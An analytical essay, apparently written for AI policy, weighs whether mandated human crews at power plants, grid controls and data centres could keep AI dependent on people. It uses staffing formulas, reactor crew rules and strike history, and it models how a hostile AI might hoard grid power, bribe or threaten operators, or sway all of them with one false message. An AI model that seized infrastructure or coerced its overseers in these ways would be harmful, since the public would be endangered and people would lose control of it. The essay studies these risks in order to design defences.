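The right-hand column matters because an AI would not have to supply everyone with power. It could cut off homes, shops and factories, save the fuel for its own servers, and postpone most repairs. Una describes how human operators, given some warning, might do much the same. They would cut off whole districts, split the grid into islands so that one failure could not spread, and disable alarms that shut plants down for minor faults.

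A grid island can be large. During the blackout of August 2003, which shut down more than 265 power plants, an island in western New York kept nearly 6,000 MW running. That would power between three and four sites the size of Colossus 2, including their cooling. Una stresses that people had to work quickly to isolate that island. An AI with access to the grid's controls might do the switching itself, but it could not put a fallen line back up.

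This reply refutes the claim that an AI would die within days. National Geographic supports it by describing small grids with solar panels, batteries and automatic controls that could run for weeks or possibly years. Diesel backup would help an AI much less, since most generators would stop within a day or two without someone to refuel them and check the oil.

But load-shedding is only a temporary solution. A prepared AI might have a year or so before failing servers and worn parts became a serious problem. Within that year, it would need machines that could repair turbines, restring power lines and eventually make chips. If it had none at the start, it would also have to build them with whatever industry was still running.

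### Enough robots, and good enough

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, most of them for research or marketing. Humanoid output was doubling every six months, but the trend may not last because the base was so small. Factories also made about 570,000 robotic arms, with output doubling every eight years, and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners.

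If an AI needed the labour of 30 million people, and a humanoid robot could match a person and work all three shifts, ten million robots would be enough. Making them at the 2025 rate would take about 600 years. Denain and Rivière think that if robots suddenly became useful enough to set off enormous demand at the end of 2027, making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. At 5 to 10 million a year, making ten million robots would take one or two years.

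Present output is therefore weak evidence for the broad view. Robots are scarce mainly because they are not yet worth buying, and production could rise quickly once they were. But three things would slow the replacement of people:

- Robots wear out. The size of a fleet is yearly output multiplied by years of service, so if each robot lasted one year, a factory system making ten million a year could never sustain more than ten million. Lee regards repair costs as one of the largest obstacles.
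- Repair work needs good hands. Dexterous hands could triple the number of precision gears in each robot, and the supply of those gears already limits the world to about 500,000 humanoids a year. Warehouses can manage with simpler grippers, so the robots that sell first may be of little use on a power line. Steel for Fuel's *On linemen, robots, hands, and brains* places line repair among the hardest manual jobs to automate, because the setting changes every time.
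- Robot factories need people too. Denain and Rivière estimate that ten million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers and then 40,000 to 120,000 staff. They leave out robots that build robots, which would eventually reduce those numbers.

Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. If so, better software would make existing machines far more useful. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most jobs if people redesigned equipment for them, for instance by adding bigger knobs.

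*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues formally that some physical work will stay human. Let α be the computing needed to replace one unit of human labour in an essential task, L the labour the task uses, and Q the most computing the world will ever have. If α × L is greater than Q, machines can't take over the task completely. The condition is plausible, but the proof assumes an efficient economy that already assigns people part of the task, and better software would lower α. The result also doesn't establish how many people would remain, which could be ten million or ten.

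### Hands that take instructions

An AI may not need robots to reduce its dependence on skilled people. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) expects AI systems to direct human labourers before factories become automatic. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and the AI would tell each one what to do next. Forethought guesses that physical output could rise about tenfold: twofold from better workers, threefold from better-run firms, and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs. It calls this a rough note, and the estimate relies on AI direction closing gaps between average and top performers, which it might not do.

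If we leave out the office workers, who add to the workforce rather than reduce the number of workers needed, output per worker would rise about sixfold. Five million people could then do the work of 30 million. That is still far more than Cotra's few thousand, and if output also grew sixfold, the work would again take 30 million.

The effect on skill may matter more than the effect on numbers. If an earpiece lets a newcomer do a technician's job, the technician loses the leverage of being hard to replace. The cameras would also record the unwritten know-how that AI Impacts counts as a safeguard. A broad mandate could therefore keep millions of people in their jobs while they trained their replacements.

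Lee hopes that people would refuse to live under such direction, but some already accept a mild form of it. A reader of Understanding AI pointed out that Amazon's warehouse staff pick and pack items as a machine directs, and would not know if a hostile AI had chosen the destination. The reader also noted that drivers follow routes from Google Maps. People can therefore be present at a site without understanding what their work is for.

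### A mandate in the millions

As long as machines can't do Lee's last 1 per cent, employers will pay people to do it even if no law requires them to. A broad mandate starts to cost money once robots can do the work more cheaply. It then has to keep whole crews employed even though employers would save money by replacing them. It would also have to fix the size of those crews, because the productivity gains that Forethought describes would otherwise shrink them.

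If the law reserved the jobs of 30 million people and 5 per cent of them were in Japan, the country would have to find 1.5 million workers, equal to nearly 14 per cent of its projected labour shortage. Many would need years of training, and more than half of respondents to Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) already reported difficulty finding qualified candidates. A mandate that large would be noticed by a finance ministry, and whether it lasted would depend partly on how many working-age people each country had.

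## How many workers it takes to fill the posts

The few thousand workers of a narrow mandate and the millions of a broad one come out of the same calculation. A round-the-clock post needs somebody for all 168 hours of the week, and one full-time employee covers only a small part of that. So

workers = sites × posts per site × 168 ÷ (weekly hours × share of paid time actually worked).

The estimate of about five people per post assumes that operators have a 40-hour week and are present for 85 per cent of it, with holidays, sickness and other leave taking up the rest. Each operator then covers 34 hours a week, so filling a post for all 168 hours takes 168 ÷ 34 = 4.94 operators. A staffing workbook for jails from the US National Institute of Corrections (NIC) calls the number of people per post a shift relief factor.

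### Checking the figure of five

A 40-hour week is a reasonable assumption. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, said plants should aim for operating staff to work an 8-hour day and a 40-hour week. It also wanted plants to employ enough people to avoid heavy routine overtime.

The 85 per cent figure agrees with a worked example from the Social Security Administration (1986). Its imaginary employee is paid for 2,080 hours a year but misses 303.5 of them: 155.7 for annual leave, 75 for sickness, 68 for public holidays and 4.8 for administrative leave. The remaining 1,776.5 hours are 85.4 per cent of the total. An average year has 8,766 hours, so filling one post around the clock would take 4.93 such employees.

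Soon, a scheduling software company, publishes a lower factor of 4.47 for the United States, mostly because it doesn't deduct annual leave. American law doesn't require employers to give any, so Soon deducts only public holidays, sickness and three days of training. Adding the Social Security Administration's 155.7 hours of leave raises the factor to 4.86. Soon's factor for Britain is 5.18, based on the 28 days of leave required by law and a 37.5-hour week.

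Training can push the factor higher. OMB's *Estimating Employment Levels and the Employment Summary (Schedule Q)* (2025), guidance from the White House budget office, tells federal agencies to subtract training as well as leave when they calculate each employee's available hours. The deduction is large for reactor operators. Southern Nuclear (2021), which runs reactors in Georgia and Alabama, says they spend a week in the classroom and simulator for every five weeks of work. That leaves about 28 of the 34 hours and raises the factor to 5.9.

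*Nuclear Power Station A*, a case study by the shift-work consultancy CIRCADIAN, describes a plant that had six crews and considered cutting to five, which would have saved about $800,000 in payroll. With six crews, each covers 28 hours of the week, almost exactly the time a crew has after leave and training. With five, each would cover 33.6 hours, so there would be hardly any time for training without overtime.

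Small sites also need extra workers because staff numbers have to be rounded up. One post at the British factor of 5.18 takes six people if they can't work anywhere else, which is 16 per cent more than the formula gives. Neighbouring sites could avoid this by sharing relief staff, but this may not be legal. Under the conditions in eCFR's *Licenses*, for example, an American reactor operator's licence covers only the facility that the NRC issued it for.

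### Work that can wait, and posts that move

The factor of five applies only where somebody must be present at every moment. APCO International's *Determine Net Available Work Hours (NAWH)*, a staffing tool for emergency call centres, restricts its version of the calculation to positions that need continuous cover or whose number depends on the volume of calls. Repair work has its own formula:

workers = hours of work needed in a year ÷ hours one person works in a year.

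The two formulas can give very different answers for the same places. If 50,000 substations each needed 200 hours of repairs a year, including travel, the total would be 10 million hours, which about 5,600 people could cover at 1,776.5 hours each. Keeping one person at every substation day and night would take 247,000 people, 44 times as many. A law that reserved repairs for people would therefore require far fewer workers than a law that required someone to be on site at all times.

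The amount of repair work varies from week to week. If the worst storm week brought ten times the usual work and every job was urgent, utilities would need ten times the crew, or about 56,000 people. They would need fewer if they borrowed crews from regions the storm had missed. Even 56,000 is less than a quarter of the number needed for permanent attendance.

A train's crew travels with it, so the calculation for railways should use the average number of trains running at once instead of the number of sites. If a country had 1,000 trains running at any moment and reserved two posts on each, it would need about 9,900 people, plus some extra to cover the time crews spend waiting away from home. At ports, dockworkers have to be at a berth only while a ship is there, so a berth that is busy for 60 hours a week needs 1.8 people per post instead of five.

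An occupation's total headcount is therefore a poor guide to how many workers a mandate would require. Line workers, dockworkers and train crews do a lot of work that a law could reserve for people without requiring anyone to be on standby overnight.

### The minimum crew at an American reactor

American nuclear power is a good test of the formula because the law already sets a minimum number of people. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, allow only licensed operators to handle a reactor's controls, with limited exceptions. A licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. Anyone operating equipment outside the control system that could change the reactor's power needs that operator's knowledge and consent.

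The NRC published its minimum crew sizes in 1983, after the Three Mile Island accident, so that plants would have enough licensed people on shift for normal running and emergencies. These minimums still apply to existing plants, although newer rules let companies propose crews that suit the design of future reactors. The crew includes senior operators, who direct the work, and operators, who handle the controls.

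| Reactors and control rooms | None running | One running | All running |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor | 1 senior + 1 operator | 2 + 2 | 2 + 2 |
| Two reactors, one control room | 1 + 2 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 3 |
| Two reactors, two control rooms | 1 + 2 | 2 + 3 | 3 + 4 |
| Three reactors, two control rooms | 1 + 3 | 2 + 4 | 3 + 5 |
| Three reactors, three control rooms | 1 + 3 | 2 + 4 | 4 + 6 |

Two running reactors need five licensed people if they share a control room, but eight if they are at separate one-reactor plants. Multiplying the number of sites by a fixed number of posts doesn't account for this kind of staff sharing.

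The US Energy Information Administration's *How many nuclear power plants are in the United States* counts 94 reactors at 54 plants in March 2026. Nineteen plants have one reactor, 31 have two, three have three and one has four. The crew rules do not list a four-reactor plant, but we can treat it as two plants with two reactors each.

With every reactor running, the country would need 265 licensed people on shift if each pair of reactors shared a control room and each three-reactor plant had two control rooms, or 337 if every reactor had its own. Filling those posts would take 1,300 to 1,700 workers at 4.9 people per post, or 1,600 to 2,000 after allowing for the heavy training that reactor operators do.

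About twice that many people actually hold licences. NRC's *Operator Licensing* gives roughly 3,600 active licences for power reactors, or 38 per reactor and 67 per plant.

One likely reason is that many licence holders don't work on shift full time. The regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, require only seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every three months to keep a licence active, which is about 11 per cent of a full-time job. Instructors and managers can stay licensed and fill in when needed, giving plants a reserve that the formula doesn't include.

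Plants also have good reason to run more than the minimum crew. NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-77* (1991) describes an emergency at a New England plant where the staff on duty struggled to classify the event, notify the authorities, follow emergency procedures and fight a fire at the same time. Two of the five fire brigade members never went to the fire because they had to start an emergency pump. The plant also notified Vermont and Massachusetts late.

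People would be most needed in an emergency. A crew that can supervise working software on a quiet night may be much too small to switch the software off and run the plant by hand. If a mandate is meant to ensure that people can do that, legislators have to base the number of posts on the worst hour they are planning for, which could easily double the number.

### From the control room to the whole plant

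Most people who work at nuclear plants don't operate the reactor. Vinoski's *The Nuclear Workforce* puts direct employment at about 52,900 in 2025, based on a University of Southern California study. Operators and technicians hold 11,500 to 13,200 of those jobs, skilled trades such as electricians and pipefitters 8,200 to 9,100, and engineers 6,900 to 7,400. American reactors also have 4,800 to 5,500 security staff, and they have more guards than licensed operators. The remaining 17,500 to 20,000 workers range from radiation-safety specialists to office staff.

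A mandate could stop at any of several points in that workforce.

| Whom the rule covers | Workers, all US reactors | Workers per reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum licensed crew | 1,300–2,000 | 14–21 |
| Everyone with an operator's licence | 3,600 | 38 |
| All operators and technicians | 11,500–13,200 | 122–140 |
| Operators, technicians and skilled trades | 19,700–22,300 | 210–237 |
| All direct employees | 52,900 | 563 |

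The figure in the bottom row is 26 to 40 times the one in the top row, even though the reactors and the electricity they produce are the same. People who say a law should "keep humans running the power plants" could mean either figure.

Older figures support the larger total. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Modelling employment in the American nuclear power sector* (2020) counts 62,170 direct jobs at 104 reactors in 2013, or 598 per reactor. *Jobs*, from the industry's trade association, NEI, gives a range of 500 to 800 employees per nuclear plant. That range fits the national totals only if "plant" means a single reactor. If it meant a whole site, the 54 sites would employ at most 43,200 people, well below both Vinoski's estimate and NEI's own total of more than 70,000 for the sector.

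Even a count of all direct employees leaves out people a reactor needs. The OECD agency excludes some headquarters staff and the contractors who come in to refuel the reactor, and it treats jobs at fuel factories and equipment suppliers as indirect. An AI that had lost all those people would still have to refuel the reactor eventually. So a mandate meant to keep AI dependent on people, and not just to give them a veto, might have to cover more workers than the number in the table's bottom row.

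Nuclear guards are also a political precedent for a staffing rule on this scale. NRC regulations require security staff at every operating site, and the nuclear industry has kept thousands of people in those jobs. A narrow mandate covering 1,000 data centres would need about twice as many workers as American nuclear security does. Data-centre operators might still not accept it, since the danger from an unguarded reactor is easier to explain.

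### Power stations and grid control rooms

The three groups of American power workers that the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts add up to about 43,700 people. Dividing each group by 4.94 gives the greatest number of round-the-clock posts it could fill:

| Occupation | Workers in 2025 | Round-the-clock posts they could fill | Expected workers in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant operators, except nuclear | 29,800 | 6,000 | 28,300 |
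| Grid distributors and dispatchers | 8,600 | 1,700 | 8,700 |
| Nuclear reactor operators | 5,200 | 1,100 | 4,900 |

The real numbers of posts are probably lower, because some of these people train, supervise or work ordinary office hours. The 5,200 nuclear operators also outnumber the licence holders, perhaps because operators usually start unlicensed and qualify later.

Grid control rooms vary in size, though by less than the areas they serve. GUC's *Spotlight on Electric* shows two operators sharing a 12-hour day shift at a city utility. If two also work at night, the room needs about ten people. A manual from ERCOT (2025), which manages most of the Texas grid, lists a shift supervisor in charge of six kinds of desk, for tasks such as real-time balancing, transmission security and connections to neighbouring grids. At least one kind of desk has more than one position. Assuming one person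 fills each position day and night, that makes at least eight posts, including the supervisor's, and about 40 workers.

Those two examples allow a rough guess at how many grid control rooms the United States has. If a typical one employs between ten and 40 people, the 8,600 distributors and dispatchers would fill between 215 and 860 of them. The estimate could be far off if most utilities employ many dispatchers away from the main desks, but the number is clearly far below 50,000.

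Existing grid rules also distinguish control-room staff from field workers. The certification standard described in FERC's filing applies to organisations that oversee reliability across a region, operate transmission lines, or balance supply with demand. A related training standard excludes field switching personnel, who go out to operate equipment by hand. A mandate that copied this coverage would reserve dispatchers' jobs for humans but let machines replace field workers at the breakers, where a narrow mandate most needs people.

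As with the dispatchers, a mandate takes workers from the rest of the economy only when it keeps people in posts that employers would otherwise have cut:

extra workers = mandated workers − people whom employers would have kept anyway.

The bureau expects the three occupations to shrink by about 1,700 jobs between 2025 and 2035, as control rooms become more automated and some kinds of power generation decline. A law that froze employment at its 2025 level would cover 43,700 people but take only about 1,700 from the rest of the economy by 2035. If machines could do everything, all 43,700 would hold their jobs only because of the law.

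### Three sizes of mandate

The number of workers needed can vary widely. The table below compares three round-number cases with an American labour force of about 170 million and with the shortage of 11 million workers projected for Japan in 2040, and includes the real figures for American reactors.

| Mandate | Sites | Posts per site | Workers | Share of US labour force | Share of Japan's projected shortage |
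|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum crews at US reactors | 54 | 5–6 | 1,300–2,000 | 0.001% | 0.01–0.02% |
| Breakers at large sites | 1,000 | 2 | 10,000 | 0.006% | 0.09% |
| Small crews at many sites | 10,000 | 3 | 150,000 | 0.09% | 1.4% |
| Whole crews everywhere | 50,000 | 20 | 5 million | 2.9% | 45% |

The 10,000-worker case is close to one of the earlier worldwide estimates for data centres, which was 10,200 people if the untracked sites average 20 MW. Each country would have to find only some of these workers. Japan, for example, would need about 500 if it had 5 per cent of the sites.

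A mandate for 150,000 workers would still take up a tiny part of the labour force, but that comparison starts to mislead, because the mandate would need 3.4 times as many people as now work in all three of the American power occupations above. Filling the posts could be trivial or very difficult, depending on the qualifications the law demanded. If the posts required the skills of those occupations, employers would have to train most of the workers from scratch, which takes years. Recruitment would be much easier if the posts required only trustworthy people who could open a breaker and telephone for help.

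The five-million case would be hard for any country to staff. Twenty round-the-clock posts take about 99 people at each site. That is a small number for a nuclear plant, which has nearly 1,000 direct employees on average, but far too many for an unattended substation. A law covering 50,000 sites would have to include many small ones, most of which would not need 99 workers. A careful legislature would give large plants more posts and small sites fewer, and would probably need well under five million workers.

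Many of the five million would also be people who already do these jobs. If employers would have kept 60 per cent of the five million without a law, the mandate would require two million extra workers, about 1.2 per cent of the American labour force. As machines improved, the number of extra workers would climb towards five million. The demographic objection to a broad mandate is therefore weak in the first few years but grows stronger as the mandate becomes more important for safety.

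A country with a smaller labour force needs a larger share of its workers to staff the same number of sites. Japan's labour force is roughly 70 million, so if it had to staff as many sites as the United States does in these examples, the shares would be about 2.4 times as large: 0.014, 0.2 and 7 per cent. In practice it would have fewer sites. If the number of sites were proportional to the labour force, Japan would need about two million workers for whole crews everywhere, which is again 2.9 per cent. If ageing shrinks the labour force while the number of sites stays the same, the share will rise.

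The median American power operator or dispatcher earned $105,080 in May 2025. At that wage, the 10,000-worker mandate would cost about $1 billion a year, the 150,000-worker one $16 billion and the five-million-worker one $525 billion. The last figure is probably too high, because whole crews would include many lower-paid jobs. At the median wage for all American workers, $50,980, the five-million-worker mandate would cost about $255 billion a year. These figures are total wages, so the extra cost would be lower where employers had already filled the posts.

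### Which input moves the total most

Because the formula multiplies and divides, a 10 per cent increase in the number of sites has the same effect as a 10 per cent increase in posts per site. What differs is how far each input could reasonably vary. Starting from the middle case of 10,000 sites with three posts each, and changing one input at a time, gives these totals:

| Input | Range tried | Workers | Largest total ÷ smallest |
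|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 1,000 to 50,000 | 15,000 to 741,000 | 50 |
| Posts per site | 2 to 20 | 99,000 to 988,000 | 10 |
| Weekly hours | 48 to 35 | 124,000 to 169,000 | 1.4 |
| Share of paid time worked | 90% to 70% | 140,000 to 180,000 | 1.3 |

The argument over numbers is almost entirely about which sites the law covers and how many people it requires at each, because working conditions change the total much less. A country could cut its working week from 40 hours to 35, give everyone more leave, and still need only six workers per post instead of five. That would matter to an employer's budget, but the increase is small compared with the difference between a narrow mandate and a broad one.

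The number of sites has the widest range here, but in an industry with few sites the number of posts can matter more. The United States has 54 nuclear plants however the law is worded, yet they could require 1,300 workers or 52,900, depending on the number of posts. For data centres, the total depends mainly on the number of sites, and so on how small a building the law covers.

Legislators could also let one crew cover several sites. If each crew of 20 served 50 sites instead of one, the largest case would require about 100,000 workers rather than five million. But at any given moment, most sites would have nobody there to restart a pump or open a breaker by hand.

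## How small a group can be before it is won over, forced or replaced

Cutting the number of posts makes a mandate easier to staff, but it leaves a hostile AI with fewer people to persuade, threaten or replace. So the smallest crew that could stop an AI system may not be the safest.

In her debate with Lee, Cotra worried about coercion and willing defectors once AI needed only thousands or hundreds of workers. She did not explain why the danger begins at that scale, but a rough calculation supports her. The world has about six billion adults. If one in a million would knowingly help an AI take over, it would have 6,000 helpers, more than enough if it needed only 1,000 workers and could direct them through earpieces. An AI that needed 30 million workers would have to win over one adult in 200.

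That calculation assumes that anyone will do. A mandate that requires a licence makes the pool much smaller. America has about 3,600 licensed reactor operators, and if one person in a million would volunteer, probably none of them would. The AI would have to persuade particular people instead of finding people who already agreed with it, though it would know whom to approach.

### Two people at a hundred sites

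Suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance (a made-up figure) of winning over any one operator by argument, bribery or threats, and that operators respond independently of one another. If either of the two people at a breaker can open it alone, the AI has to win over both to keep the power on, and its chance of doing so is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent.

Two-person rules usually require both people to act, as when two officers must turn separate keys to launch a missile. That prevents a rash launch, but a breaker is meant to make a shutdown easy. If both operators had to turn a key to cut the power, the AI could prevent a shutdown with only one of them on its side. If each operator had an independent 10 per cent chance of siding with the AI, it would succeed 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent of the time.

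If n sites each have a failure rate of f, then

chance that at least one site fails = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With 100 sites and a failure rate of 1 per cent, that is 63 per cent. The chance that all 100 fail is one in 10²⁰⁰. How much protection the sites give therefore depends on how many of them the AI needs:

| Sites the AI needs, out of 100 | Chance that it gets them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 26% |
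| 5 | 0.3% |
| 10 | Less than one in ten million |
| 100 | Effectively zero |

Extra sites help against an AI that needs most of them, but not against one that can survive at a single site, since each new site gives it another chance. Having operators at a site still does no harm, because a site where the AI has won over both operators is no worse than one that never had any.

Adding people at each site helps against both kinds of AI. A third post would reduce the chance of at least one failure among the 100 sites from 63 per cent to 10 per cent, and a fourth would reduce it to 1 per cent. At five workers per post, going from two posts to four would take about 1,000 more people, which is trivial for a national labour market. The drawback is that more people would be able to cut the power by mistake or out of spite. If each operator had a 1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, the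 chance of a needless shutdown at a site would be 10 per cent with ten operators and 18 per cent with 20.

An AI's chances also depend on how long it needs the breaker left alone. If it needed only one shift, it could choose one worked by operators it had won over. If a site's ten operators worked in five fixed pairs, there would be a 4.9 per cent chance that it had won over at least one pair. To keep the site running for a week, it would need all ten operators.

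The 10 per cent is also the chance for a single attempt. If an AI could try five times, with the same chance each time, it would win over 41 per cent of individuals and 17 per cent of pairs. But people who refuse may report the approach. If half of them do, the chance of at least one report is 70 per cent when the AI approaches two operators once each, and 99.7 per cent when it approaches ten. This risk of being reported is probably the best argument for making an AI deal with many people, though it depends on those people recognising the approach as suspicious and the police taking their reports seriously.

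### One message to every operator

All of this assumes that operators make up their minds separately. Suppose instead that there is a 5 per cent chance of something that sways every operator at every site at once. To keep the comparison fair, set the remaining individual risk at 5.3 per cent, so that each person still has a 10 per cent chance of being on the AI's side. Then

chance that a pair fails = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² = 5.3 per cent.

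| | Independent operators | Operators with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A given pair fails | 1% | 5.3% |
| At least one of 100 sites fails | 63% | 28% |
| All 100 sites fail | Effectively zero | 5% |

A shared weakness makes isolated failures rarer, but the whole crew is far more likely to fail together. It also removes most of the benefit of a larger crew, because a crew of four would still fail 5 per cent of the time.

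Real operators would share several weaknesses. A convincing false message could reach all of them at once. They might also have the same employer. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing, so a handful of executives could order most of the operators to leave the breakers alone. If every site used the same alarm software, one fault or intrusion could hide a problem from everyone. AI Impacts tentatively suggests that a politically diverse workforce would be harder to win over than a like-minded one. A strike in Northern Ireland half a century ago supports this.

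### Fourteen days in Ulster

In May 1974 a strike brought down Northern Ireland's government, an Executive in which Protestant and Catholic parties shared power, in two weeks. The strikers were Protestants who opposed a plan to give the Irish Republic a say in the region's affairs. The Ulster Workers' Council, which called the strike, was tiny. *Fourteen May Days* (Anderson, 1994) describes about a dozen people at a meeting the weekend before the strike began.

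Most workers in Northern Ireland ignored the strike call on the first morning. *Belfast on Strike* (Miller, 1974) reports that only 50 to 100 of the 10,000 men at the Belfast shipyard voted to support it. But power workers had cut the electricity supply to 60 per cent by lunchtime, and factories without power sent their staff home. By the sixth day, electricity output was about a third of normal, according to Melaugh's *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*. On the thirteenth day, the strikers announced that Ballylumford, the largest power station, would close at midnight. A total blackout would have stopped the pumps at every water and sewage plant, according to Time's *The Protestants Strike for Power*. The head of the Executive resigned the day after the announcement.

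Britain had 16,500 troops in Northern Ireland but could not use them to replace the power workers. On the fourth day of the strike, the Executive learned that the Army couldn't run the power stations on its own. Merlyn Rees, the British minister responsible for the region, later told Parliament that the forces could keep essential services going only to a limited degree, and that in some areas they needed help from managers, who did not give it (Hansard, 1974).

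Troops had managed better a generation earlier, when they took over three London power stations after 1,300 manual workers walked out in December 1949. The newspaper report *Servicemen Take Over London Power Stations* mentions that draughtsmen, accountants and technicians had volunteered to keep the stations going until the servicemen arrived. An MP who knew the industry suggested in Hansard (1970) that troops could not possibly run complex modern stations of 2,000 MW. Newer machinery may explain part of the difference, but so may the help that troops got from technicians and other staff in 1949.

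Willing workers at one Ulster station also could not make up for strikers at another. On 21 May only two stations were running, and one of them, Coolkeeragh, depended on a single faulty generating set, the commerce minister John Hume told the regional assembly (Hume 1974). About 40 per cent of Coolkeeragh's staff, most of them Catholic, were still reporting for work, but the strikers could block them because they controlled Ballylumford, the larger station. Cabinet papers described by Phoenix, in *Debate raged on how to handle strikers*, record a warning to Hume that Ballylumford would close completely if the willing staff at Coolkeeragh were allowed to do their jobs.

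The power workers won with help from armed Protestant groups, which blocked roads and threatened people who went to work. Miller describes 200 masked men with clubs and guns marching into one factory and ordering everyone out. Edwards, in *The Road to Sunningdale & the Ulster Workers' Council Strike*, quotes Paddy Devlin, a member of the Executive, calling the strike a coup. Anderson calls it a lock-out, because most people stayed at home out of fear or for lack of electricity. He also notes that whoever controlled the port of Larne controlled the approach to Ballylumford, so the armed groups could have cut the electricity supply without the power workers' agreement.

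Miller thinks this account underrates the strike's popularity, which grew once it began to succeed. Melaugh likewise considers Protestants' sense of alienation a more important reason for the outcome than control of electricity. If they are right, the station crews were powerful partly because a million people outside the stations shared their grievance. Two isolated operators at a data centre would not have that kind of support.

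### The same power station three years later

Many of the same groups called another strike in May 1977. This time the workers at Ballylumford, who controlled about two-thirds of Northern Ireland's electricity, refused more than once to support it despite heavy pressure, according to Lynn and Melaugh's *United Unionist Action Council (UUAC) Strike (1977)*. Elsewhere, gunmen killed a bus driver because he was working. The power stayed on, and the organisers gave up after 11 days.

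Phoenix's *Determined planning to defeat Paisley* cites state papers in which officials gave several reasons for the different result. The strike lacked a single clear aim, people feared losing their jobs in a worse economy, and the police and Army steadily supported the public. The government had also flown in 1,200 extra soldiers before the strike began, and the police had set up a squad to deal with intimidation.

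The two strikes suggest that an operator's chance of giving in varies, rather than staying at a fixed figure such as 10 per cent. It changed at one power station within three years, for reasons that affected the whole workforce at once, which is the assumption behind the shared-weakness model. The second strike also suggests that a small, well-known group can hold out against threats when the state protects it.

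### Eleven thousand controllers and ten

On 3 August 1981 American air traffic controllers walked out over pay, hours and stress. NTSB's *Air Traffic Control System*, an investigation by the federal transport safety agency, reports that about 11,400 of 17,272 took part. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and then dismissed those who stayed out.

Flights continued during the air traffic controllers' strike even though two-thirds of the workforce had gone. About 60 per cent of scheduled flights took off on the first day, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Air Traffic Controllers Strike*. The NTSB found that the system could then handle between 75 and 83 per cent of the airlines' earlier schedules. According to Time's *Turbulence in the Tower*, some 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike and 500 military controllers kept the system running. Together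 they made up about a third of the normal workforce. Butterworth, Schultz and Schultz (2005), in *More Than a Labor Dispute*, put the military figure at 900 and credit a contingency plan that the aviation authority had prepared.

The government could do without the strikers at once, but it could not fully replace them for years. Recruits were easy to find, with 1,763 people applying for the vacant jobs in New York alone in the first five hours, but training them took much longer. GAO, the audit office of Congress, counted 13,200 fully qualified controllers just before the strike and about 3,400 after it. By September 1985 the total workforce was back to 12,500, including trainees, but New York's regional control centre still had 48 per cent fewer controllers than before.

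A much smaller group had more effect in 2019. Controllers were working without pay during a long federal shutdown, and on 25 January staff shortages at two control centres led the aviation authority to temporarily halt flights into New York's LaGuardia airport. President Trump agreed to reopen the government the same day. CNN later reported that about ten controllers had stayed home. Their absences were not a declared strike, which federal law forbids. Pressure for a deal had been building for weeks, so the ten controllers may only have affected when it happened.

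In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas. They went back to work after three days, when employers offered a 62 per cent pay rise over six years. The two sides left their dispute over automation for later talks. Nobody tried to replace the dockworkers in those three days, so the strike doesn't show how long they could have kept the ports closed.

| Dispute | Who stopped work | Duration | Result |
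|---|---|---|---|
| Ulster, 1974 | Power workers, then most of industry | 14 days | Government fell |
| Ulster, 1977 | Some workers, but not those at the main power station | 11 days | Strike failed |
| US air traffic control, 1981 | About 11,400 controllers | Permanent for most | Flights continued and the strikers lost their jobs |
| US air traffic control, 2019 | About ten controllers | Part of a day | Flights into one airport stopped and the government reopened |
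| US ports, 2024 | About 45,000 dockworkers | Three days | Large pay rise |

A group's size doesn't reliably predict whether its refusal to work will succeed. Ten absences mattered in 2019 because nobody else was ready to work those positions that morning. In 1981 the government had a plan and thousands of qualified people who were not on strike. Mandated operators' ability to keep an AI system switched off would also depend on whether replacements were ready. American reactors have licensed managers and instructors who can fill in when operators are ill, but they would also help an owner break a refusal, as supervisors helped the government do in 1981.

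### How an AI differs from an employer

A strike is an open dispute between people, in which strikers announce their demands and the other side answers. An AI trying to keep its power supply would have no reason to announce anything, so operators might never learn that there was something to refuse.

Machines could not replace the workers in any of these cases. Reagan had to find other people who could direct aircraft. A mandate would put an AI in the same position, because only a person could legally fill the post, but the AI or its owner could still find a more obliging person. Once robots could do the work, an AI that ignored the law would not need a person at all.

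The Ulster strikers also had an easier task than operators at a breaker. A power station needs constant attention, so its workers could reduce the supply by staying away, and anyone who frightened them away helped the strike. At an ordinary breaker, the power stays on unless someone acts, so threats that emptied the building would help the AI. Coercion works much better for driving people away than for making them do skilled work, as the Army's difficulties in 1974 suggest. Chokepoints that need continuous human work should therefore resist threats better than those where a person has to step in.

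A strike also only has to cause enough hardship to make a government give way. Northern Ireland still had about 30 per cent of its usual electricity on the eighth day, according to Rees in Hansard, and the Executive fell before the threatened blackout. An AI that controlled the grid and did not care about the public could send that much electricity to its own servers, and would not give way because homes had no water. The strike is therefore good evidence that a few power workers can apply political pressure, but weaker evidence that they could physically shut down such an opponent.

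In one respect, strikes may understate what operators could do. The air traffic controllers who struck in 1981 risked their careers for better pay and hours, and many people thought they were wrong. Operators who believed that an AI was seizing power would have a stronger motive and probably more public sympathy, but they would first have to be convinced that it was happening.

### What persuasion experiments measured

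Experiments on AI persuasion give some idea of how easily an AI might change an operator's mind. *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports an experiment in which 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. The AI was arguing for the truth, which may have made its task easier.

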